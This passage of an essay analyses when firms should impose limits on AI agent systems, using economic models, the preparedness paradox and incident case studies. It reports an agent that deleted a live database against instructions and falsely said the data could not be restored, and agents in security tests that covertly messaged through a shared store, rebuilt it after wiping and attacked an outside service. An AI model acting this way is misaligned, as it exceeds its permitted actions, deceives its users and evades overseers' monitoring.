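A retailer will buy the limit if the other nine have it, because the limit is then worth about £77,200 to that retailer. If none of the others has it, the limit is worth only about £66,700, because there is a 17% chance that another retailer's cascade will cause the loss anyway. In that case, no retailer buys it. Yet if all ten did, each one's yearly risk would fall from 18% to 4%, and each would save about £718,000 a year.

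The limit would be worth less than £11,000 to a retailer with 100 unprotected neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations a firm's incentive to protect itself approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

If a few firms adopt the limit, that may be enough to lead the rest to adopt it. In the example, once three retailers have the limit, it is worth just over £70,000 to a fourth, and slightly more to each one after that. An industry body that persuaded three retailers could leave the rest to follow out of self-interest. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives the conditions under which a few firms can tip the others in this way when firms differ from one another.

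Kunreuther and Heal also examine other remedies, including liability, fines, insurance, third-party inspections and regulation. If the first retailer had to compensate everyone its cascade harmed, it would count the full £80,000 and buy the £30,000 limit.

### How much risk a firm should leave in place

Even a firm that bears the whole loss shouldn't try to remove all of it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm that protects some information, such as a customer list. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) the chance if it spends z. L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The firm's net benefit is

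[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

and it should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

In one of Gordon and Loeb's cases, the expected loss is $400,000 and the first $100,000 of spending halves it, saving $200,000. The next $100,000 would cut the loss from a half to a third of its original size, saving about $67,000, which is less than it costs. The best amount to spend is therefore $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. For two broad families of the function S, they proved that the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, and it is often much less.

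They also found that the most vulnerable information isn't always the best place to spend. In one of the two families, with L at $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. Some secrets can leak in so many ways that protecting them would cost more than it saves. The same may be true of an agent with dozens of open channels, since restricting one of them changes little, so the firm may do better to withdraw the agent.

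The conditions behind the 37% figure often don't hold for agents. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed cost, that no loss is catastrophic, and that the firm cares only about average losses. They don't model one investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks. But dividing agents into cells has a large fixed cost, and a weakness in a shared language model affects every cell. If the retailer can choose only between no limit and a £60,000 limit that cuts its expected loss from £100,000 to £20,000, it should buy the limit, even though the price is 60% of the expected loss.

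Gordon acknowledged in an interview with Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, that the model's results change with fixed costs and with how returns diminish. The original model also counts only the firm's own losses. Farrow (2016) notes in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended it in 2015 to include losses outside the firm.

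### Waiting for better information

The Gordon–Loeb model covers a single moment, so a firm can't use it to decide when to spend. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn addressed timing in a 2003 article that recommended a "wait-and-see" approach. They treated security spending as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. Such an option has value when the firm may learn something before it decides.

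Suppose the retailer will retire its agents in ten years, and the limit costs a non-refundable £300,000 upfront instead of £30,000 a year. The retailer thinks 2% and 0.5% are equally likely, but in a year a study will show which is right. The table shows the gain over ten years compared with never buying the limit, ignoring interest.

| Choice | If the chance is 2% | If the chance is 0.5% | Average |
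|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | £500,000 | −£100,000 | £200,000 |
| Wait a year, then buy only if the chance is 2% | £420,000 | £0 | £210,000 |

Waiting is better by £10,000, even after counting the extra risk of a year without protection, because it avoids spending £300,000 on an unneeded limit.

This result depends on the retailer learning something definite soon. If the study takes more than 15 months, buying the limit now is better. If there is no study and the retailer only watches for incidents, it learns almost nothing from a year without one. It then buys the same limit a year late, and its average gain falls to about £150,000.

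The result also depends on the retailer being unable to get its money back. If it could rent the limit for £30,000 a year and cancel at any time, starting now would be worth about £20,000 more than waiting, provided it cancelled if the study showed that the chance was 0.5%.

### Letting attacks identify the weak points

A firm can also learn where to spend by letting some attacks succeed. Böhme and Moore (2010) call their model of this the "iterated weakest link". A defender faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. The attacker knows the cost of every attack and always chooses the cheapest one that still works, provided it is profitable. The defender has only a rough idea of these costs, so it may guess wrongly which attack will come next.

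Böhme and Moore compared a defender that must buy all its defences at the start with one that can add more after each attack.

| Defender's uncertainty | Defences if it must buy all at the start | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start if it can add more | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
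| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender that can add defences later suffers more attacks but wastes less money than one with only one chance to choose them. Its return on security spending is 52.8%, compared with 31.2%. At high uncertainty, the defender with only one chance gives up because it can't tell which defences are worth buying. The defender that can react later still finds it worthwhile to protect the most obvious weak points first.

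Chips and PINs on payment cards reduced fraud in British shops, as the banks expected, but fraudsters then made more use of cloned cards at foreign cash machines and stolen card details online than the banks had forecast. Many banks later gave customers PIN readers for online payments. The banks would have found it hard to know beforehand how much to spend on those readers.

This is the strongest argument for waiting, because it applies even to a firm that knows the threats and could buy a defence against each one. But in the model, each attack costs the defender $25,000, while its asset is worth $1 million and earns $50,000 a round, so the defender can survive many attacks and learn from them. If one attack could destroy the asset, the defender would have no later round in which to use what it learned. The model also leaves out harm to the public, and Böhme and Moore accept that governments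 may still need to act for that reason.

People also learn less from accidents than from attacks. An attacker looks for the easiest way in, so a successful attack reveals a weak point that other attackers are likely to use. When two of AWS's own programs interfered with each other, no one was looking for a weakness, and fixing that fault doesn't help predict where the next one will appear.

A firm can also learn before it is attacked. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to include work done while engineers are still designing a system. That work reduces the defender's uncertainty about its weak points and makes attacks more expensive. The retailer can therefore choose better limits at the start if it tests its agents before launch.

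### Wildavsky's case for resilience

*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, makes the broadest case against preventing dangers in advance. Wildavsky argued that coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them, which he called resilience, is usually better than predicting and preventing them, which he called anticipation. But he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

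*Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, summarises two of Wildavsky's arguments. The first is that people reduce risks over time by trying things, making mistakes and learning from them. The second is that wealth protects people because it pays for better food, safer homes and doctors, so a safety rule that costs too much can do more harm than good. Wildavsky defended these views in a letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), written days after the accident at Three Mile Island.

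His position is persuasive for limits against specific failures. The retailer's engineers could easily imagine 50 cascades. At £30,000 each, limits against all of them would cost £1.5 million a year, and most of those cascades would never happen. The same money could pay for on-call staff, tested backups and shutdown drills, which would help with any failure, including ones nobody imagined.

The argument is much weaker against general limits. A cap on total refunds works whatever caused the bad refunds, so the retailer doesn't have to predict the cause. In this respect a cap is closer to resilience than to anticipation, because it leaves the firm with enough money to recover when a failure happens.

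Wildavsky had also written, with Weiner in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), that people would need to anticipate difficulties if "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe". A group of agents with a spread number well above 1 and no caps on what they can spend or delete comes close to meeting that condition.

### Harm that nobody can undo

When harm is irreversible, the value of waiting can become an argument for limits. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. A developer can build on a wilderness later but can't restore it after building, so preserving it for now has extra value if people may learn more about what it is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying a decision to take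 an irreversible action.

Suppose the retailer is deciding whether to let its suppliers' agents copy its customer records, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The retailer thinks sharing is equally likely to earn it £200,000 or cost it £150,000, so sharing now is worth £25,000 on average. If it waits a year, it gives up £20,000 of the possible gain but learns whether sharing is safe. It then has a 50% chance of earning £180,000 and otherwise loses nothing, so waiting is worth £90,000 on average.

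Here, waiting means keeping the limit, because the retailer can't reverse the release of the records. In the earlier example, waiting meant doing without a limit, because the retailer couldn't get back the £300,000 it would pay for one. The arithmetic has the same form in both cases. Some decisions involve both kinds of irreversible step, since the OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as the harm it prevents. The retailer then has to compare the sizes of the two.

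Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on the assumption that information about development will arrive with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. That often isn't true of agents. If the retailer keeps its records private, it may never learn what its suppliers' agents would have done with them, and a year's delay would gain it nothing.

A small trial can provide information with limited risk. The retailer could give one supplier's agents a set of invented customer records and see where the copies go. This won't reveal everything that could happen with real records, but the retailer can delete the trial data and try again.

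### The price of adding limits later

A limit may also become harder to impose while a firm waits. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes the best-known statement of this problem, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that early on, when people can still control a technology, they don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow".

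Limits are harder to impose later, partly because people come to depend on the technology. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, and those who benefit from keeping it then obstruct control. This happens inside firms too. Before the shop's 40 agents start sharing notes, an engineer can divide them into cells by changing the design. A year later, dozens of tasks may depend on notes that the division would block, and each manager will have a reason to keep the connections that help their own department.

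Even a small price rise can outweigh the benefit of waiting. In the example with the one-year study, waiting was better by £10,000. If the limit's price rises from £300,000 to more than £320,000 during that year, buying now is better.

Collingridge's argument also counts against acting early, since a firm that does so may limit the wrong thing. The retailer could spend £300,000 on dividing its agents and then discover that the danger was a payment tool they all shared. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem isn't a true dilemma. For agents, there is often a practical way around it. The retailer can send every payment through one checkpoint from the start and set the cap later, once it knows how much its agents normally pay. Building the checkpoint early avoids most of the cost of adding it to a working system, and changing the cap afterwards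 costs little.

Waiting doesn't always make limits more expensive. Limits that need new software today may come as standard features in a few years, so a firm with a few loosely connected agents could reasonably wait for them.

### Failures small enough to learn from

Wildavsky's argument and Böhme and Moore's both rely on learning from failure, which requires failures that a firm can survive. Limits can help keep failures that small. If a false refund rule appears in one of the shop's cells, the staff can read it in that cell's notes, and the daily cap keeps the loss small when it could otherwise be far larger.

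This gives supporters of resilience a reason to want some limits before the first incident, but not every limit, because operators would learn very little about how a system fails if it never failed.

Small failures are also an imperfect guide to large ones, because a network of the kind Watts modelled can produce both. Firms may learn too narrow a lesson from a small failure, as Knight did from its earlier, smaller loss.

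### When to wait and when to act

The disagreement mostly comes down to facts about the particular limit and the particular failure.

| Question | Reason to wait | Reason to set the limit now |
|---|---|---|
| How bad could one failure be? | The firm could absorb and repair it | It could ruin the firm, or nobody could undo it |
| Can the firm remove the limit later? | No, most of the cost is sunk | Yes, cheaply |
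| How will the firm learn more? | Soon, from tests or other firms | Only from a serious incident of its own |
| What will the limit cost later? | The same or less | Much more |

A cap on the shop's refunds is easy to justify before any incident. The payment system already counts refunds, and a manager can raise the cap in a minute. Without the cap, a false rule could cost the shop $1,500 a minute.

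Cells are harder to judge, because they take a lot of work whether they are built at the start or added later. An organization with three agents and no shared notes could wait until it knew how many agents it needed. One about to connect 40 agents should probably decide before connecting them, when dividing them takes the least work.

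## Why decisions wait for an incident

A manager who wants to divide the shop's 40 agents into cells before anyone connects them has to ask for money to prevent a loss that nobody has seen. Some firms have good reasons to wait, such as a study that will soon show whether they need the limit. Others put off limits that are plainly worth the price, then add them within weeks of an accident.

### The preparedness paradox

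Suppose a second technician at Knight Capital had checked the installation in July 2012 and noticed that one server lacked the new code. Someone would have copied it over in a few minutes. Nobody would have learned that the check had saved the firm more than $460 million, and a manager looking for savings a year later might well have dropped the check.

Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. The value of a precaution is the loss without it minus the loss with it, but people only ever observe one of the two. After a disaster, they know the loss without the precaution and can estimate how much of it they could have avoided. If the precaution was in place and the year was quiet, they know only that it cost money and nothing happened.

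The paradox is weaker for limits that leave a record of what they block. When the shop's payment system refuses a refund that would exceed the daily cap, it can log the refusal, and staff can check whether the refund was a mistake. They can't do this when the limit consists of leaving a connection unbuilt, because nothing is logged.

The argument is also easy to abuse, because someone selling a useless precaution can point to the same year without incidents and claim that the precaution worked. Such a year isn't evidence that a precaution works, though it's also only weak evidence against it.

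### The year-2000 repairs

The best-known example is the work programmers did before 1 January 2000. Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so 1900 and 2000 were both stored as 00. A program calculating the age in 2000 of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65 instead of 35. Firms and governments spent years finding and fixing such code, and very little went wrong when the date arrived. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion.

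The quiet New Year of 2000 could mean that the Y2K repairs worked or that the danger had always been small. Suppose a quiet New Year was 90% likely if the danger was real and the repairs were good, and 99% likely if there was never much danger. Someone who started with even odds between these explanations should then move only to about 52 to 48 in favour of the danger having been small.

Comparing places that made many repairs with places that made few is more informative. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States, but also had few serious failures. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the money was wasted. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old custom-written software and received corrected versions of programs that American companies had already paid to fix. Both replies are plausible, but nobody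 can determine how much they explain without knowing what would have happened if the repairs had not been made.

The fault was real. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail. In Sheffield, England, hospital software miscalculated mothers' ages after the date changed, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. People still dispute how much of the spending was necessary. Fixing a bank's ledger was probably worth many times its cost, while replacing office equipment that used dates only to label printouts probably wasn't.

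The year-2000 repairs are a large exception to the rule that people wait for an incident. Most of the failures were expected on a known date, so nobody could keep postponing the work. The problem was simple enough to explain to a board of directors, and some shop tills had already shown it by rejecting payment cards that expired in 2000. A cascade among agents has no known date, and how it would spread is much harder to describe in advance.

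### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Politicians can spend on disasters before or after they happen, and elections show which choice voters reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared five American presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, across about 3,100 counties. They added up federal spending in the three years before each election on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They adjusted for each county's usual voting and the national result in each year, so their estimates depend on changes within counties.

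Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The researchers measured spending as ln(dollars per person + 1) and found that each one-unit increase in relief raised the party's vote share by 0.454 percentage points. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 points. Overall, the party gained one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent on relief.

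Yet the preparedness spending worked. A 1% increase over two four-year election cycles was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage during the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the fall was worth about $49 million, while the 1% increase cost about $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore saved more than $7 in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated the total saving at about $15 per dollar after adding later cycles and allowing for interest and for flood defences wearing out. This is an average over past projects, so the next project would save less if governments had already chosen the best ones.

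Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent about $3 billion a year on disaster relief, more than 15 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

Voters seem to reward disaster relief over preparedness at least partly because they prefer money in hand. Healy and Malhotra divided relief into direct payments to individuals and collective spending, such as grants to clear debris, and found that only the direct payments won votes. Among several possible explanations for the broader pattern, they list the preparedness paradox, in which voters can't see the flood damage that didn't happen. That doesn't seem to explain this result, because people can see a cleared street.

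The estimate is too uncertain to show whether voters would reward preparedness if it, like relief, came as a payment to them. Its margin of error includes both no effect and an effect as large as that of relief payments.

Living through a disaster may not change voters' minds either. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study, which concluded that voters oppose this spending less because they lack experience with disasters than because they lack information about how preparedness compares with relief. If this is right, people who want limits on agents in advance can make some progress by explaining them, without waiting for an accident.

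### Insurance that people buy after the flood

Homeowners respond more strongly to experience, but the response doesn't last. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) follows flood insurance in the United States over 18 years and 643 large floods. Flood insurance suits such a study because owners decide each year whether to buy it, and the federal government sets the price nationally and doesn't raise it for a home that has just flooded.

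After a flood, the number of flood insurance policies rose by up to 9%. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect had disappeared.

Most towns already had decades of flood records and detailed maps of the properties at risk. One more flood added very little to this information, so a homeowner who had used all of it would hardly have changed her mind. Gallagher considers two explanations for the rise and fall in purchases. Residents may forget past floods, or they may move away and be replaced by newcomers who count only the floods since they arrived. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers are at least part of the reason.

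Purchases also rose in towns that hadn't flooded but shared a local television market with one that had, by about a third as much as in the flooded town. The increase didn't depend on how far away the flood was within that market, or on whether the two towns had similar flood histories. People seem to have responded to the news coverage without considering whether it applied to them.

*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014) found the same brief rise in Georgia, using three decades of records from 153 counties.

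Firms also lose the people who remember an incident. If the three engineers who dealt with an outage leave, their successors may see only a limit that slows them down. But a cap in a payment system stays until somebody removes it, whereas a homeowner has to renew flood insurance every year. The months after an incident are therefore a good time to build limits into software rather than rely on promises to be careful. Gallagher similarly suggests that insurance contracts lasting several years, or renewing automatically, could keep cover at the higher level it reaches after a flood. He also cautions that the insurance usually costs 30% to 40% more than the damage it is expected to cover, and that some people may buy too much of it in the first year.

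### Near misses

A near miss often makes people less likely to add a limit, even though it reveals a danger without causing harm.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose project succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. They rated the manager in the near-miss case about as highly as the one whose project succeeded, and rated both differently from the one whose project failed.

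In a second set of experiments, people chose between a safer and a riskier course. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew about near misses took more risk. They didn't necessarily think failure had become less probable, but they worried less about the same probability.

*The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior* (Sundali, Safford and Croson, 2012) summarises a later study by the same team. In that study, people were less likely to insure a house against floods if it had escaped damage in a hurricane, and less likely to leave a house that had survived earlier storms.

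Results from gambling are less consistent. When Sundali and colleagues examined four hours of roulette at a Nevada casino, some players avoided numbers next to the last winner and others sought them out. But those players had narrowly missed a win, not a loss as an operator does in a near miss. Sundali and colleagues also describe a simulated roulette game that is closer to the operator's situation. Players who had narrowly escaped a big loss felt luckier than those who had narrowly missed a win, and they bet more in the next game.

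A near miss gives the staff some reason to trust the shop's cap if the cap stopped a false refund rule after $200. But if the rule died out by luck, they should usually be more worried than before. Suppose the shop had thought it 90% likely that such rules appear once in 100 years on average, and 10% likely that they appear once every two years. It would then have put the chance of one appearing in any given year at about 6%. If one appears in the first year, that estimate should rise to about 43%. The fact that the rule died out is only slightly reassuring, because many false notes die out by chance even in a group where they tend to spread. Even if the shop halved its estimate of the danger from each rule, its estimate of the total danger would still be more than three times as high as before.

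Describing a near miss differently can reverse the usual reaction to it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the summary of another study by Tinsley, Dillon and a colleague, on hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Writing "no customers were affected" in an incident report therefore encourages more risk-taking than writing "the fault would have reached every customer if the batch had run an hour earlier", even when both are true.

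### Credit for the people who put out fires

Prevention takes up employees' working hours, and managers decide whose hours to reward. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why most firms get so little from improvement methods that have produced dramatic results in a few companies. They concluded that the trouble usually came from how a new programme interacted with the firm's existing pressures and habits, and rarely from the methods themselves.

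The title quotes an employee interviewed for the paper. *Superstitious Learning*, an article in The Systems Thinker, gives some of the reasons behind the remark. Staff can easily find a defect and quickly repair it, while improving the process that produces defects takes time and may not work. Companies also reward people who fix emergencies and overlook those who prevent them.

An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible manager can decide to cut prevention. A team of engineers has 100 hours a week and spends 20 of them on prevention. Each fault takes four hours to repair, so the team can repair 20 faults in the other 80 hours. If the manager cancels the prevention work, the team can repair 25 faults a week and immediately looks more productive. But if the number of new faults then grows by 2% a week from 20, more than 25 arrive each week after 12 weeks. The team falls behind,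 and nobody has time for prevention. The manager may then blame the engineers for the backlog without connecting it to the decision made three months earlier.

Repenning and Sterman's evidence is thinner than that of the other studies. Their companion paper, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002), bases its theory on one company's attempts to improve two core processes, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it describes people inside a firm, who resemble the engineers and managers who decide on limits for agents more closely than voters and homeowners do.

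### Before, during and after three incidents

Three recent cases follow the expected order, in which a firm changed its system only after the damage.

| Case | Before | Incident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, late 2025 | It released software in stages but configuration all at once | Two bad configuration changes disrupted customers' websites | It releases most configuration in stages too |
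| Replit, July 2025 | An agent building an app could change its live database | The agent deleted live data | Replit separated development databases from live ones |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents in security tests shared a store of software packages | They used it to exchange messages | OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store |

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025 it failed to deliver much of that traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December it failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications that rely on it. The first failure began with an automatic update to a program that identifies bots. The second began while staff were trying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites.

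In both cases Cloudflare had sent a configuration change to its data centres in hundreds of cities at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released new software much more carefully. A new version went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system could withdraw it automatically as soon as it detected a problem. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90% of servers within seconds.

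Cloudflare had built a defence against the danger of sudden changes, but used it for only one of the two kinds of change. Fast changes were useful because a new protection is worth most when it arrives before the attackers, but the company later judged that it rarely needed to move that fast. Teams could have released configuration in stages before the outages, but Cloudflare later said that this took each team a lot of effort, so they did it inconsistently. A team had to do the extra work right away to prevent an outage that might never happen.

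After the second outage, Cloudflare declared a "Code Orange", which gave the work priority over everything else at the company and allowed teams to stop their other projects. It had declared one only once before, also after a major incident. Cloudflare built a shared tool called Snapstone that releases configuration changes gradually, watches for trouble and reverses the change if necessary. Because its own security systems had delayed the repairs, it also prepared backup ways for staff to reach 18 important internal services. More than 200 people practised using these backups on 7 April 2026.

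Cloudflare also changed how its programs handle bad input. In November, a program crashed when it couldn't read the new file. Such a program should now keep using the previous file or, if that is missing, let visitors through without the check.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but nothing outside the agent enforced that instruction. The agent deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin was able to restore the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically keep development databases apart from live ones, a safeguard that software firms had used for decades because human programmers also sometimes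 run the wrong command.

The OpenAI case differs because there was a warning first, when monitoring flagged the agents' message board.

### Firms that have no story to tell

These cases can't show how often firms wait, because a firm that adds a limit in time has no outage to report.

Suppose 100 shops use refund agents, and 60 of them set a daily cap at the start. In the first year, four of the 40 shops without a cap suffer a large loss that becomes public, and all four then add one. A researcher who reads the public reports finds only those four shops with caps, all of which waited for a large loss, even though 60 of the 64 shops that now have a cap set it at the start.

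Some limits were in place before the disasters they helped with. The Chicago exchange already had its five-second pause when prices collapsed in May 2010. Knight had automatic stops for some of its trading strategies, and the federal rule it broke had been in force for months. Cloudflare's staged software releases probably prevented an unknown number of outages.

Even in these examples, whether a firm waited for an incident depends partly on which incident one counts from, because a limit that came before one disaster may have followed another. American stock exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, so the breakers were already in place when the market fell in March 2020.

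The studies of voters and flood insurance largely avoid this problem. Healy and Malhotra included counties with both little and severe damage, and Gallagher compared flooded communities with ones that hadn't flooded that year. No comparable study seems to exist for limits on agents. Researchers would need to take a random sample of firms, whether or not they had suffered an outage, and find out when and why they introduced each limit. Until then, it is reasonable to say that incidents often lead to limits, but not that firms rarely introduce limits without an incident.

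### The last failure or the next one

When a firm finally acts, the incident also influences what it builds. The people who pay for the reform want to know that the same thing can't happen again, so a narrow repair is easy to approve.

Cloudflare's two outages came less than three weeks apart. In November, code written in Rust assumed that a file would be readable and crashed when it wasn't. In December, code in another language, Lua, looked for something that didn't exist. Cloudflare now forbids that shortcut in Rust in almost all its code, a rule that would have prevented the November crash but not the December one. Staged releases would have kept both outages small, because they limit the damage from a bad change whatever is wrong with it.

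Cloudflare adopted both kinds of reform. It presents Snapstone as more than a fix for past failures, since a team can use it for any configuration the team considers risky. But somebody still has to recognise the risk, so a danger that nobody has thought of may be left out. Cloudflare also says that the completed work would have avoided both outages. This is probably true, but it's a weak test, because the engineers knew exactly what had gone wrong when they designed the new system. A kind of failure that Cloudflare has not yet had would be a better test.

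Replit's separation of databases protects live data from misunderstood requests, false beliefs and bugs alike, as long as the agent is working on the development copy. It does not stop an agent from sending a wrong e-mail to every customer.

OpenAI's first response, wiping the store, was narrower and left in place the conditions that had produced the first message board. Agents soon built a second, and many went on to attack Hugging Face. The first board showed that isolation had failed, and the company could have asked which other shared services agents could use in the same way before starting more of them. That question is easier to ask now than it was then, when the activity had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

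An incident can even draw effort away from prevention. Officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the agency's growing focus on relief came partly from criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The critics had concentrated on how badly the government helped the victims. Better help was a reasonable demand, but it does not strengthen buildings before the next earthquake. A firm whose customers complain mainly about slow updates during an outage may likewise improve its updates first. Cloudflare set up a dedicated communications team as part of its programme, but it also went ahead with the engineering work.

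## What can justify limits without an incident

A manager who wants to limit an agent before anything has gone wrong needs evidence other than an accident. Near misses, deliberately introduced faults, stress tests and simulations can supply some of it. The manager can also argue from the worst case without estimating how likely a failure is. If the firm still isn't persuaded, courts, insurers and legislators can make it more expensive to do nothing.

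### Near-miss reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people aboard died. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

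The Aviation Safety Reporting System is meant for learning without accidents, but NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set it up in April 1976 after an accident.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send safety reports to NASA, which can't punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine people or suspend their licences if the violation was accidental, they reported it within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Two analysts read each report within five working days. Staff later remove the names and destroy the original, and NASA has never revealed a reporter's identity.

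By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Many alerts concern small things, such as a painted X at Los Angeles airport that pilots could miss in bad weather. The airport agreed to enlarge and move it after an alert in 2023.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew from about 400 a month in its early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying didn't become 22 times as dangerous. The ASRS entry in SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, advises caution with any statistic based only on the number of reports.

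NASA also has no authority to correct the hazards it hears about, so somebody else has to act. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, nobody acted in time to prevent a collision. Airliners and helicopters came close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, according to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) figures reported by Michigan Public (2025). In 85 of these cases, or about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near the airport, killing 67 people.

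According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. Gizmodo reported that officials had reviewed the close calls one by one. Eighty-five close calls in the same place suggest that something is wrong with the route, even if each one alone can look like bad luck or a pilot's error. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA didn't act on warnings from local controllers. Congress had approved ten more daily flights the year before the crash, apparently without knowing about the data, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

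Nothing like the aviation system exists for agents. Reid and colleagues note that the main public databases of AI incidents record harms only after they become public, and that firms worry about their reputations. Nobody collects reports of the smaller failures that firms find and contain internally, which would be the most useful. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) also calls for incident reporting.

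A firm could estimate its risk much faster from such reports than from years without an incident. Suppose the British retailer logs ten false instructions a year that spread to a few agents and then die out, and its engineers judge that one in 500 of these would become a £5 million cascade. The yearly chance of a cascade is then about 2%, well above the 0.75% at which the retailer's £30,000 limit pays for itself. Even if the true figure is one in 1,000, the limit is worth buying. Near misses can also reassure people, so the retailer should decide beforehand how many will trigger a review and who must carry it out.

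### Breaking things on purpose

Around 2010, Netflix engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random while customers were using them. It ran during working hours, when staff could respond. Because any server could be shut down on any day, engineers had to build services that could keep running without it. A later exercise, Chaos Kong, simulated the loss of a whole AWS region.

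In September 2015, DynamoDB failed in the same region where it failed again ten years later. Netflix said it had only a brief disruption and credited its practice with Chaos Kong. This is a company's account of one outage, but the failure was real and not staged by Netflix.

Reid and colleagues recommend similar tests for groups of agents. Testers can make an agent unavailable, corrupt its output, delay its answers or have two tools contradict each other, then see whether the system contains or amplifies the fault. They can also test human reviewers by mixing known bad outputs into the requests reviewers are asked to approve, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

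The shop could plant a harmless false note in one cell, such as a rule about a product that doesn't exist, and count how many agents copy it. This gives a direct estimate of the spread number and tests whether the cells work. If the note stays in its cell in all 60 trials, the rule of three puts the chance of escape at no more than about 5% for notes of that kind.

A test covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject. Chaos Monkey shuts servers down, but the AWS support site failed because the system behind it returned wrong answers. The fallback would have worked in a test that only switched that system off. Tests of language-model agents therefore need to include false claims that sound plausible.

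Live tests can also do damage. Netflix could replace a server in minutes, but the shop can't easily recover a refund it has paid by mistake. The shop could test with marked orders on which the payment system won't pay refunds, or test a copy of the system, although a copy has no real customers and may behave differently.

### Stress tests

In 2009, American regulators asked whether the country's 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession than most forecasters expected. They concluded that ten of the banks together needed about $75 billion more capital, and made them raise it. The size of the shortfall didn't depend on how likely the deeper recession was.

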